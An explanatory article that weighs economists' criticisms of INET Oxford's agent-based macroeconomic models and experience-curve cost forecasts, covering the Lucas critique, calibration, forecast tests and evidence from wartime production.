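# Criticisms of INET Oxford's complexity economics and experience-curve forecasting, and the replies

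## What the Oxford group does and what its critics dispute

Complexity economics treats an economy as a network of many different people, firms and banks whose behaviour changes as they interact. Its practitioners rely heavily on computer simulation and large datasets, and most drop the usual assumption that everyone makes the best possible choice. The Complexity Economics Programme at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford (INET Oxford) is one group that works this way. Its members include mathematicians, physicists, geographers and computer scientists as well as economists. On the programme's page, *Complexity Economics*, they liken the economy to an ecosystem or a brain.

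J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist by training, directs the programme. According to INET Oxford's *J. Doyne Farmer* page, he co-founded Prediction Company, an automated trading firm later acquired by the bank UBS, and is now chief scientist at Macrocosm, a company he co-founded that sells economic models of the kind he defends in his academic work. His deputy, François Lafond, works on innovation, productivity and forecasting, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr François Lafond* page. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) brings together a decade of the group's work on predicting how technologies improve.

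Economists object to two of the group's methods, agent-based models and experience curves. An agent-based model simulates an economy built up from individual households and firms. An experience curve forecasts what a technology will cost from how much of it the world has produced. Neither method depends on the other, so an economist could consistently accept the experience curves and reject the simulations.

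### Agent-based models and the standard alternative

An agent-based model (ABM) is a computer simulation in which many households, firms or banks follow decision rules and interact step by step, without the assumption that they choose optimally. Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, describes how to build one in three steps. The modeller first picks the agents that matter and gives each a method for making decisions, then reproduces in software how the surrounding institutions work, such as how a bank screens mortgage applications. Finally, the computer runs the simulation. In each period, the agents act on the information they have and the program calculates the economic consequences, which become new information for the next period.

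Farmer's example of a decision rule is how people sell houses. A seller looks up recent sales of comparable homes and asks about 5% more. If the house hasn't sold after a month or so, she cuts the price by about 10%, and repeats this until it sells or she gives up. If comparable houses sold for £400,000, she would start at £420,000, then drop to £378,000 and then to roughly £340,000. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines of "if–else" statements. In a simulated city with thousands of such sellers and buyers who search within their budgets, unsold houses pile up when buyers are scarce, and prices respond slowly. Farmer reports that this also happens in real housing markets. He says that buyers in Washington DC outnumbered sellers by more than ten to one at times during the bubble that ended in 2008, and that the ratio reversed after the crash.

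Some of the rules modellers give agents are obvious, such as "buy undervalued assets" for a value investor. Others come from psychologists' experiments or from records of how people made similar choices. Modellers can also give agents a goal and a learning algorithm and let them improve by trial and error.

By contrast, the standard macroeconomic model, known as dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE), has optimising agents who respond to random shocks. Economists usually add rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are correct on average within the model. A house seller in such a model would choose the price that maximised her expected wellbeing, and her beliefs about buyers would contain no systematic error. Few economists take this description literally. The usual defence is that people may behave *as if* they optimised, closely enough for the model to predict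 well. Optimisation also gives every modeller the same procedure for deriving behaviour, which Farmer concedes is an advantage.

Farmer replies that optimisation becomes impossible to compute once a model contains many different agents, so a DSGE modeller must simplify the economy until the model can be solved. An agent-based modeller never has to find the optimum and can simulate millions of agents on a laptop. Farmer also argues that rational expectations suit only easy problems. Children soon learn how to force a draw at noughts and crosses, and from then on the theory describes their play very well. In chess nobody has found the optimal strategy, so a theory that assumes players use it is of little help.

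Booms and crashes also arise differently in the two kinds of model. Without outside shocks, a DSGE model under reasonable assumptions settles to a fixed point, so a crisis has to start with an outside shock, whereas an ABM can generate one internally. Farmer and several co-authors built a small model of a financial market with two investors: a fund that buys when an asset looks cheap, and a bank that borrows to invest. The bank follows the Basel II banking rules, under which it may borrow more when recent prices have been calm. The extra borrowing pushes prices up, and eventually the market becomes so unstable that it crashes. When calm is measured over a two-year window, the cycle takes about ten years, and it repeats even without outside shocks.

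When Farmer and his co-author Christoph Aymanns presented this model at the OECD, a discussant from the Bank for International Settlements objected that the cycle would vanish if the bank had rational expectations. Farmer agrees that it would, but asks whether that is a defect or a virtue, since few investors in 2007 seem to have understood what was coming. He and the discussant disagreed over whether a modeller may simply assume that the bank is backward-looking, and much of the argument over ABMs is about the same question.

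Every such model also has parameters, which are numbers that someone has to choose, like the seller's 5% and 10%. Calibration means setting them so that the model fits data. Validation means checking the model against data not used in calibration. The distinction matters because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any past record and still forecast badly.

An agent-based model of the Washington housing market, which Farmer built with Robert Axtell, John Geanakoplos, Peter Howitt and others, shows how the two fit together. The team set households' housing budgets from census data and sellers' pricing habits from property listings, without consulting the market-wide figures they hoped to reproduce. They then ran the simulation from 1997 to 2010 and compared the results with nine measures of the real market. This was a real test, but an easier one than a thirteen-year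 forecast, because the team supplied the actual interest rates, lending terms and migration as the simulation ran.

### Experience curves and Moore's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour and materials needed for an aeroplane fell steadily as a factory built more of them. The generalised version, called the experience curve or Wright's law, is the observed tendency of unit cost to fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. As a formula,

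c = c0·Z^(−b)

where c is the cost of one unit, Z is the total number of units produced so far, c0 is the cost when Z equals one, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the curve is a straight line with slope −b. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage fall per doubling, the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b).

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used 41 years of data to estimate b at 0.38 for solar panels, which gives a learning rate of about 23%. A panel that costs $100 today would cost about $77 once cumulative production had doubled, $59 after a second doubling and $45 after a third. In *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) cite a survey showing that most published learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. They add that b is mostly close to zero for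 minerals and fossil fuels, because their costs have not fallen much over the long run.

The rival rule is a generalised form of Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore's prediction about computer chips. Under this rule, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much is produced. Cost is proportional to e^(−mt), where t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) turned this into a statistical forecast by adding random shocks to the steady decline, and applied it to 53 technologies.

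The two rules give different reasons for falling costs, yet for most technologies they predict nearly the same costs. Devendra Sahal worked out why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, so that Z = Z0·e^(rt). Substituting this into the experience curve gives

c = c0·Z0^(−b)·e^(−brt)

The terms before the exponential are constant, so the expression declines at a steady rate b·r over time, which is Moore's law with m = b·r.

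The solar figures are consistent with this. The price of panels fell by about 11% a year (0.121 in logarithms), while cumulative production grew by about 37% a year (0.318 in logarithms). Dividing 0.121 by 0.318 gives 0.38, the same exponent that Lafond and colleagues obtained by fitting the experience curve directly. Fitting price against time alone would have produced almost the same line through the past data.

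Solar is typical in this respect. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered data on 62 technologies and found that cumulative production had risen roughly exponentially in almost every case. Wright's law forecast best in their tests, with Moore's law close behind. Cumulative production grows this steadily partly because it is a sum over all past years, so one good or bad year barely changes it. For the plastic PVC, Lafond and colleagues found that the growth rate of cumulative production varied only about a sixth as much as that of annual production, which makes cumulative production hard to distinguish from a time trend.

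The same arithmetic can produce exponents that make little sense as a measure of learning. Milk has a fitted b of about 2.6, which implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 83%. The exponent is large because it comes from dividing a 2% annual improvement in the cost measure by annual growth in cumulative production of less than 1%. Lafond and colleagues attribute the figure to how they had to estimate production from before their records began, which most affects products whose production grows slowly.

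The choice between the rules hardly matters for a forecast that assumes business as usual, but it matters a great deal for policy. If solar stayed on its past trend for ten years, both rules would put its price at about 30% of where it started. If subsidies instead raised cumulative production to twice its trend level by the tenth year, the experience curve would give a price of about 23% of the starting level. Under Moore's law the price would still be 30%, and the subsidies would not have reduced costs. As Lafond and colleagues acknowledge, the experience curve can guide policy only if production causes costs to fall, and a good fit to past data does not establish that it does.

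### The objections, and why governments have a stake in them

Critics of agent-based models object first that the behaviour rules are ad hoc, because once a modeller gives up optimisation, economic theory no longer determines which of many plausible rules to use. A related worry is the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relations estimated under one policy may change when the policy changes, because people adapt. Critics also say that large simulations are hard to calibrate, since they have many parameters and are not well suited to the usual mathematical methods of fitting. Their objection on validation is that the models have rarely been shown to work on data they had not already been fitted to.

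Critics raise three objections to experience curves. The first is reverse causality, because falling prices attract buyers and production may therefore grow because costs fall. The second is omitted variables, because research, cheaper inputs or advances in other industries may be lowering costs while production merely happens to rise. The third is selected data, because the databases contain the technologies that somebody thought worth recording, and those are disproportionately the ones that succeeded.

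The group's own papers contain most of these points. Farmer lists ad hoc rules first among the disadvantages of ABMs and devotes a section to the Lucas critique. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) begins with reverse causality and omitted variables as reasons not to base policy on a simple experience curve. Nagy and colleagues write that availability determined which technologies they included. The two sides disagree mainly about how serious the objections are and whether better data or methods can resolve them.

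They also differ over how seriously economists should take the simulations. Farmer writes that US economics departments employ essentially no agent-based modellers and that the top journals almost never publish such work. He recalls a Nobel laureate remarking on a panel that agent-based modelling had little success to show for its long history. Farmer is a party to the dispute, and his account of the journals has at least one recent exception. In 2025 the *Journal of Economic Literature*, a leading survey journal, published Axtell and Farmer's long review of the field, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*.

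Policymakers have been more receptive. According to Farmer, the central banks of England, Italy, Hungary and Spain use ABMs to analyse housing policy, and the Bank of Canada uses one alongside its conventional models for monetary policy. INET Oxford says the bodies it deals with include the UK Treasury, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. If the Lucas critique holds for these models, they will be least reliable when a bank uses them to assess a rule it has never tried.

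Governments often use experience curves to justify supporting a young industry, arguing that extra production will lower its costs until it can compete unaided. The same reasoning underlies the group's forecasts of the cost of replacing fossil fuels, in which solar power keeps getting cheaper and coal, oil and gas do not. If most of the past decline in cost would have happened without the extra production, the case for paying to speed up deployment is weaker.

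The Oxford team now plans to combine the two methods in one project. *Agent-Based Macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the UK energy department on the country's cap on greenhouse gas emissions for 2038 to 2042. The government set its first six carbon budgets without any quantitative analysis of their effects on the wider economy. For the seventh, the Oxford team and its partners, including a co-author from Macrocosm, set out to estimate the effects on growth, employment, inflation and inequality with an agent-based model. The first stage takes technology costs from the government's climate advisers. The team plans to add experience curves in a later stage, so that costs in the model fall as deployment expands. For solar power it will use a forecast of $3 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050, and any error in the assumed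 learning rate would then affect the model's estimates of jobs and prices.

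## Agent-based models: the Lucas critique, calibration and forecast tests

Governments use economic models largely to predict the effects of policies they have not tried, and the Lucas critique is a warning about that use. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by half a percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. For years the central bank aims for 2% inflation and people expect 2%. Occasionally inflation accidentally reaches 4%, and unemployment falls to 4%. An economist who fits a line to these figures will conclude that the country can lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, so the bank permanently raises its target to 4%. Workers and firms notice and set wages and prices in the expectation of 4% inflation. Because inflation no longer exceeds what people expect, unemployment returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 4%.

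The economist's line described the earlier years accurately, but it depended on people's expectations, which the policy changed. Henschen (2025), in *Some problems of causal inference in agent-based macroeconomics*, quotes Lucas's remedy of deriving macroeconomic equations from the "decision rules" of people in the economy. Lucas called it an "extreme assumption" that people's view of the future would stay the same under a different policy.

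In a 2009 article that Sethi (2010) excerpts, Farmer and the economist Duncan Foley wrote that ABMs could take adaptation and learning into account "as Lucas advocated". Whether a model does so depends on its decision rules. If the modeller tells simulated workers to ask for 2% more each year, they will keep doing so under the new target, and the simulation will show unemployment at 4% for ever. A rule such as "expect last year's inflation" does better, because the workers catch up after a year. But if the central bank raised inflation by two points every year, their forecast would always be two points too low and simulated unemployment would stay at 4%. Real workers would presumably spot the pattern. Rational expectations rule out such systematic mistakes by assumption, which is a large part of their appeal.

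### Rules that persist and agents that relearn

By 2025 Farmer had conceded that ABMs with fixed rules "potentially suffer from the Lucas critique". He replies that many rules still hold when policy changes. For example, he says investors will always look for undervalued assets, and people will always imitate each other and learn by trial and error. He thinks such heuristics adapt to a new regime without the modeller's help. The workers who copy last year's inflation adapt to a single change in the inflation target, but not to a target that keeps changing.

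Farmer also points to rules that institutions impose. The bank in his leverage model follows the Basel II rule on borrowing, and it cannot abandon that rule even if it comes to understand the economy better. If regulators change the rule, the modeller can change it in the model. Farmer's team tested alternatives to Basel II this way and found some that worked better. Axtell and Farmer report that the cycle of booms and crashes weakens or disappears when borrowing responds less to volatility.

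The model also assumes that the bank estimates future volatility by averaging past volatility, an assumption that has less support from regulation. Farmer describes this as widespread market practice, but the discussant from the Bank for International Settlements challenged the assumption. Farmer replied that few investors saw the crash coming. That is good evidence about the years before 2008 but weaker evidence about how banks would estimate risk under a new rule, which matters to a regulator using the model to rank alternatives to Basel II.

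Farmer proposes using learning algorithms where behaviour will probably change. The modeller gives the agents a goal, trains them under the old policy, trains them again under the new one, and assumes that people switch from the first behaviour to the second when the policy changes. Simulated workers retrained under a 4% inflation target, for example, would learn to ask for 4% pay rises. Farmer prefers this to rational expectations because a computer can do it and because the agents need not behave optimally. He concedes that nobody knows which of the many possible learning algorithms best match real people. The procedure also doesn't show how long the switch takes, which may be what a central bank most wants to know.

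Axtell and Farmer discuss the problem of choice at more length, citing the economist Thomas Sargent's warning about getting lost in the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Part of their answer is a study by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer that compared seven common learning algorithms in a wide range of games. The algorithms behaved broadly alike. They usually settled into an equilibrium in games where a very simple rule did, and they kept cycling in games where that rule kept cycling. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because two algorithms can both settle but on different outcomes.

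Their review also mentions an experiment that comes closer to testing the Lucas critique itself. Cotla built ABMs that reproduced laboratory experiments with human subjects, then changed the experimental set-up. He ran the model under the new set-up before testing people, and the results agreed well. The model had therefore forecast behaviour across a change of regime, although only on the scale of a laboratory, and a government can't rerun its economy in the same way.

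The group itself acknowledges that some modelling choices remain arbitrary. Axtell and Farmer write that results generally depend on the order in which agents act, and that modellers have almost no data for choosing that order. Henschen gives a similar example from outside Oxford, the "Keynes meets Schumpeter" model that Giovanni Dosi and colleagues developed in Pisa. Dosi's team tried four rules for how firms forecast demand, and the model reproduced the same number of known economic regularities under all four. The simulated economy was more stable when firms forecast more naively, so the choice of rule affected the results, but the regularities could not be used to make that choice.

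### Fitting the model to data

Economists usually fit a model by calculating the likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be under given parameters, and adjusting the parameters step by step to raise it. Nobody can write down the likelihood for a large ABM. Adjusting the parameters step by step is also hard, because "if–else" rules make the output jump. A slightly more patient seller may behave as before, or may miss a sale and set off a different chain of purchases.

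Modellers therefore tended to choose parameters by hand, picking reasonable-looking values or borrowing them from other studies. They then checked that the simulation reproduced "stylised facts", general regularities such as short recessions. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) compared their Oxford model with ten earlier macroeconomic ABMs or families of ABMs, and found a formal calibration procedure in only three.

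Henschen explains why this check is weak. Consumption and inflation rise and fall together in the Pisa model, as they do in reality, but this doesn't show whether inflation drives consumption, consumption drives inflation, or something else drives both. A government would need to know which before acting. Dosi's team nonetheless moved from such checks to policy experiments. They raised the parameter for firms' ability to innovate, saw simulated GDP grow faster, and concluded that policies favouring innovation promote growth.

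In 2017 Mattia Guerini and Alessio Moneta proposed a stricter test. They ran the same algorithm for detecting causes on the Pisa model's output and on US data from 1959 to 2014, using six macroeconomic variables. Between 65% and 80% of the causal relations matched. Guerini and Moneta guessed that this was a good result. Henschen is not so sure, since at least a fifth of the relations in one set had no counterpart in the other.

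Henschen also doubts that anyone can yet extend the test to the behaviour of individual firms. Expectations may influence both sides of a supposed causal relation, so a researcher has to hold them constant, but he argues that nobody can currently measure them. Surveys record people's guesses about themselves, and a laboratory cannot reproduce the way people pick up economic news. Chaos would add to the difficulty, because a tiny change in something the model omits could break a relation that holds inside it. Farmer can hardly dismiss this possibility, since his own leverage model is chaotic. Finally, in these models GDP influences each firm's expectations but also includes that firm's own output. The firm cares more about its own sales than about anyone else's, so the effect of a rise in GDP depends on whose output has risen.

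Henschen considers these problems solvable in principle and says they affect macroeconomics generally, so his argument is not a reason to prefer DSGE models. It is a reason not to trust an ABM's policy experiments merely because the model looks realistic. He may be too pessimistic about laboratories, given Cotla's result.

Farmer's main reply on calibration is to set parameters using data on individual households and firms. He also argues that the standard models themselves have too many parameters. The usual macroeconomic series go back about 80 years, or roughly 300 quarters, and they move closely together. Samuel Wiese, then Farmer's graduate student, compressed them into about 500 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The Smets–Wouters model, a standard central-bank model, has at least 40 or 50 free parameters. Farmer thinks this is too little data to estimate so many parameters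 usefully, even with strong prior assumptions.

For parameters that individual records do not reveal, the Oxford team uses Bayesian inference, which starts from Bayes's theorem:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ)·p(θ) / p(y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the data, and p(θ) for the modeller's beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is hard to calculate, so Wiese and colleagues instead run the simulation many times with different parameter values and train a neural network to learn which values tend to produce which output. They then give the network the real data, and it returns a range of plausible parameter values.

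They calibrated seven parameters this way, or partly this way, since three were simple on–off switches for which they tried all eight combinations. One switch, φ, governs how a firm forecasts its sales:

expected demand = (1 + sector growth forecast) × (1 + φ × firm's own growth forecast) × last quarter's demand

The best value of φ was zero in all 38 countries, as were the best values of the other two switches, which let a firm's own demand and costs affect its prices. Firms in the calibrated model therefore plan around shared forecasts, which the program computes from past data. A critic who follows Lucas would object to this first, because forecasts from past data may fail when policy changes. These parameters also come from matching average growth rates in five national series, so the team relies on the same short record that Farmer complains about. Household and company records mainly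 improve the model's starting conditions, such as who earns what and which industries supply which.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 2010 that he had once been excited about detailed ABMs, but that after 20 years "it's all still manifestos and promises". Farmer quoted the remark on a slide in a talk at the Dutch central bank. In 2025 he more or less accepted that it had been true, writing that until recently the field had no quantifiable successes against empirical benchmarks. He now bases his case for ABMs on three models.

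The oldest is the Washington housing model, which the team calibrated from household-level data. In the run from 1997 to 2010, the simulated bubble was about the right size, but it peaked too early and prices went a little too high. Simulated home ownership was around 60%, compared with an actual rate of 65% to 70%, probably because the team had little data on rents.

When the team then held interest rates at their high 1997 level, the bubble was smaller. It almost vanished when they held lending terms at those of 1997, when most buyers put down at least 20%. Farmer concludes that looser lending was the main cause. The comparison with real data gives this some support but is not a test of it, because Washington did not have 1997 lending terms in the 2000s. The result also assumes that buyers would still have predicted prices from recent trends. Farmer cites empirical studies that support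 this rule, and its predictions do adapt to some extent, since buyers in a flat market have no boom to extrapolate.

The Oxford team made its Covid forecast on 8 May 2020, before the outcome was known, and gave it to the UK government. They first estimated how many people in each industry could not work, using data on how close together people stand in different jobs. They also estimated how far demand would fall, using a 2006 American study of a flu epidemic. They then simulated the economy day by day. An industry cut its output if it ran short of workers, customers or essential supplies. Industry experts had told them which supplies were essential. For example, a steelworks needs iron and energy to operate, but it can run for two months without management consultants. The model predicted that output would fall by 21.5% in the second quarter, and the eventual figure was 22.1%.

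One quarter in one country is a small sample, and Farmer says the team got lucky in a few places, though predictions for individual industries were also reasonably good. The forecast is weaker evidence for ABMs than its accuracy suggests. Farmer himself says the model is in a sense not agent-based, because no agents make decisions. Its free parameters hardly affected the output, which depended mostly on inventories and on input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The forecast shows the value of detailed supply-chain data in a sudden shutdown, when firms had little time to change their habits.

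Wiese and colleagues ran the broadest test. Their model simulates households, firms, banks and governments, with one simulated agent for every thousand real ones. For each of the 38 OECD countries, they started the model at 20 dates between 2013 and 2017 and compared its forecasts, up to three years ahead, with what happened. The benchmarks were an AR(1), a simple statistical rule that predicts a series' next change from its last one, and an earlier ABM from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. The table gives each ABM's typical error relative to the AR(1), using the first of the team's two calibration methods.

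| Measure | IIASA model, 1 quarter | Oxford model, 1 quarter | IIASA model, 3 years | Oxford model, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3% worse | 41% better | 10% worse | 62% better |
| Inflation | 2% worse | 44% better | 2% better | 63% better |
| Household consumption | 12% worse | 60% better | 22% worse | 44% better |
| Government consumption | 1% better | 73% better | equal | 45% better |
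| Investment | 30% better | 62% better | 31% better | 58% better |

The Oxford model beat the IIASA model on all five measures in 33 of the 38 countries, and the paper's conclusion extends the claim to the AR(1). These margins are very large for economic forecasting, and may be partly due to the scoring. The team took the median error of a thousand separate runs instead of the error of their average, which favours a model whose runs stay close together. A second test compared how probable the observed data were under each ABM. About 65% of its results favoured the Oxford model, a clear but much smaller lead, though the team thinks its choice of prior put the Oxford model at a disadvantage.

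Neither benchmark is a mainstream macroeconomic model, but an AR(1) is harder to beat than it sounds. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites evidence that DSGE models are no more accurate than simple statistical benchmarks beyond one quarter ahead. The IIASA model had matched a DSGE model in an earlier test on Austria, but that result does not establish that the Oxford model would beat DSGE models, because it may not carry over to other countries. When Wiese and colleagues tried the IIASA model in 38 countries, it forecast GDP less accurately than the AR(1). Farmer says that models of this type can match mainstream ones, and calls it an open question whether they can do better. He wrote in 2025 that the group was testing its model against Bayesian vector autoregressions, strong statistical models that forecast several series jointly, but the group does not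 seem to have published the results.

Other agent-based modellers have gone further. In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) built an ABM of the euro area and report that it beats its benchmarks out of sample. In an earlier version, *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, they report that it beats both DSGE models and vector autoregressions. They also say that the model predicts the start of the 2008–9 recession without any outside shock. If these results hold up, they are the best answer so far to the complaint that ABMs have never been tested against the leading alternatives. However, they built the model long after that recession, and modellers who know that a crash happened can design a model to produce one without adjusting any parameters.

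How well an ABM does in a forecast test also depends on which mainstream model it is compared with. In *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions in the US and the euro area*, Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel compared 11 DSGE models with two Bayesian vector autoregressions and found that no model was best overall. Simple models did well in calm periods and at short horizons, while DSGE models with more financial or labour-market detail did better in recessions. The Oxford test began after the 2008 crisis and covered mostly calm years, so it shows little about how the ABM would perform in a recession.

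Even a good forecast would not settle the argument about behaviour rules. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* argues that the tables hold much of the information behind these models' accuracy. Two of the Oxford results support this view. Free parameters played only a small part in the Covid forecast, and zeros switched off firms' individual forecasts in all 38 countries. An ABM could therefore forecast well under existing policies and still have the wrong rules for a new one.

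The work on the UK's seventh carbon budget uses the Oxford model for the harder job of comparing policies. Youngman and colleagues call the model a prototype and warn that it has no bond market. Farmer had noticed the same gap, and explains that in the model "no one pays for the government's borrowing". The team has to keep simulated debt within realistic limits by other means, which matters because some of its scenarios involve extra government spending. The government's impact assessment already cites the project's policy briefing three times, according to the Agile Initiative's *How can we assess the macroeconomic and inequality impacts of Carbon Budgets?*, and the team says its discussions with officials strongly informed the macroeconomic analysis.

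## Whether production experience makes costs fall: the wartime evidence

In its model for the seventh carbon budget, the Oxford team plans to let costs fall as deployment expands. This assumes that making more of a technology makes it cheaper. But costs can follow a perfect experience curve even when an industry learns nothing from production. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun gives an example in *How useful are learning curves, really?*. Suppose scientific advances cut the cost of solar panels by 20% every two years, and each 20% cut in price doubles the amount people buy. An industry that had made 0.4 megawatts of panels by 1976 would have made 0.8 by 1978 and 1.6 by 1980. Cost would fall by exactly 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but a government could not lower it by paying for extra panels.

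The example combines reverse causality with an omitted variable, the scientific advances. Adding a time trend to the regression to represent steady progress from outside the industry usually does not solve the problem, because cumulative production grows too smoothly for the regression to separate its effect from the trend's. This is called multicollinearity.

### Nordhaus's model

The Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out how large the resulting error can be. The model in Nordhaus (2014), *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, lets cost depend on both experience and time:

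c = c0·Z^(−b)·e^(−at)

Here b is the true experience exponent and a is the rate of exogenous progress, meaning cost reduction that would occur without more production of the product in question. Price equals cost. A 1% fall in price raises demand by ε%, and demand also grows at a rate d for unrelated reasons, such as rising incomes. If production grows exponentially, cumulative production grows at the same rate, g. Then

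rate of change of cost = −a − b·g

g = d − ε × (rate of change of cost)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives g = (aε + d)/(1 − bε), and cost therefore changes at the rate −(a + bd)/(1 − bε). An economist who plots cost against cumulative production on logarithmic scales sees the ratio of the two rates:

fitted slope = −(a + bd)/(aε + d)

Suppose exogenous progress lowers costs by 3% a year (a = 0.03), d is 0.07 and ε is 1. If b is 0.1, the true learning rate is about 7%, but the fitted slope is −0.037/0.10, or −0.37, which implies a learning rate of about 23%. A government that relied on the fitted slope and paid to double cumulative production would expect costs to fall by about 23%, but the extra production would lower them by only about 7%. If b is zero, so that production has no effect on cost, the fitted slope is still −0.3 and the apparent learning rate is about 19%.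 These inputs are illustrative, but the fitted exponent of 0.37 is almost the same as the 0.38 for solar panels.

The fitted slope overstates learning whenever there is some exogenous progress and b·ε is less than 1. With b at 0.25, ε would have to exceed 4 for the slope to understate learning instead. Finding a case where buyers ignore the price is not enough, because setting ε to zero turns the slope into −(b + a/d), which is −0.53 in the example and even further from the true value. A good test also needs production that does not grow exponentially, so that a regression can estimate the time trend separately.

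Peter Thompson reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012). He made cost depend only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next, and let demand rise as prices fell. Regressions on the simulated data showed an effect of experience even though he had not put one in.

In a 2011 summary under the same title, Nordhaus also showed how unstable the estimates are in real data. For American business overall from 1948 to 2007, the fitted exponent was 0.28. When he added a time trend, it rose to 2.15, which would mean that each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by more than three-quarters. Across 34 industries, the estimates with and without a trend were almost uncorrelated (0.009). Nordhaus was chiefly worried about climate models that select the cheapest mix of energy technologies. If the learning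 rate is too high, the model overstates how much each extra unit lowers the cost of later ones and selects the wrong technologies.

### The war as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues looked for a better test in American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, for reasons that had little to do with the price of weapons. In 1940 the War Production Board had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had dropped price and cut the list to three, headed by speed of delivery. A 1943 War Department review said that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price may still have influenced the choice between two similar aircraft, but it hardly explains the overall build-up.

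Production also rose, levelled off and fell, so experience did not grow steadily over time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. The Oxford team takes this as evidence that cumulative production matters more than the current rate. But a pure time trend would have produced the same pattern, so data on one car cannot separate the effect of experience from that of time.

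They therefore assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, 23 from Ford's archives and five for ships. The second has costs for 523 products, each at one early and one late date. Some of these costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Diana Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has ten price indices for War Department contracts, and some of these indices are totals of the others.

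For the monthly data, the main regression uses changes from one month to the next:

Δlog c = α + β·Δlog Z + random error

β measures the effect of experience, and α is the change in cost that occurs however much or little experience grows. For the 523 products, the team used the change between the two dates and allowed for the time between them. Dividing α by the average change in cost gives the share due to the time trend. Labour hours, for example, fell by 6.6% a month in logarithms. The trend accounted for 2.2 points of this, and experience for the other 4.4, which is the exponent of 0.217 multiplied by monthly growth in cumulative production of 20.1%.

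The table converts the 2020 draft's exponents into learning rates, with and without the time trend.

| Dataset | Learning rate without a trend | Learning rate with a trend | Share of cost decline due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs (523 products) | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices (7 of the 10 indices) | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In the version published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2022, Lafond and colleagues describe experience and exogenous progress as important "in roughly similar proportions".

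These results support Nordhaus on the direction of the error, because the learning rate falls in all three datasets once the trend is included, and by about two-fifths in two of them. The Oxford team accepts that much technological progress has nothing to do with experience of making the particular product, and advises governments to support innovation more broadly as well. But it rejects the conclusion that learning is an illusion. An experience effect remains in each dataset and is clearest in the labour hours, where it is about ten times its standard error. In the contract prices, neither the experience effect nor the trend is statistically significant once both are in the regression, so the 54% is little more than a rough guess.

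The shares also depend on how fast production was growing, so the wartime figure of "about half" should not be used as a rule of thumb for other industries. In the labour data, cumulative production grew by about 20% a month, whereas for solar panels it has grown by less than 3% a month. With the same α and β but solar's growth rate, experience would account for only about a fifth of the decline instead of two-thirds. This is not an estimate for solar, because exogenous progress there is surely slower than in a wartime aircraft factory. For a subsidy, the relevant number is the learning rate estimated with the trend included.

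The trend is also hard to interpret. Kenneth Arrow, who brought learning by doing into growth theory, called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" (quoted by Geanakoplos in *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*). In the labour data, the trend lowers hours by more than 20% a year, and progress that fast seems unlikely without the war. Some of it may reflect machinery that firms bought because of wartime orders, or methods they copied from each other. If so, the experience term understates the effect of government demand. The Oxford team tried to detect such spillovers by adding total war production to the regressions, but the results were inconsistent.

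### Weak points in the wartime estimates

The most damaging check concerns the contract prices. The main regression assumes that every index has the same underlying trend. In the *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) report that when each index can have its own trend, the coefficient on experience goes from −0.106 to 0.004. The estimated effect vanishes, but the standard error of 0.083 is large enough that the original figure could still be right. The same change makes almost no difference in the labour data. It cannot be tested on the 523 products, because two observations per product are too few to estimate separate trends.

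The team also left the Quartermaster index, which covers goods such as clothing, out of the main contract-price regression because its prices rose while those of the other services fell. Clothing was a familiar product long before the war, so there was reason to expect its prices to behave differently. Even so, excluding a series because of its slope makes the remaining series look more uniform than the full set.

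Other checks change the labour result but don't overturn it. Replacing current experience with the previous month's halves the experience effect and implies that the trend accounts for more than half of the decline. Allowing factories to forget raises the trend's share from 33% to 46% at the best-fitting rate of forgetting. But when the team let random shocks to labour hours persist over time, the trend changed sign and experience remained important. Together, these checks make it fairly safe to say that experience mattered in the labour data, but they don't support a precise figure for its share.

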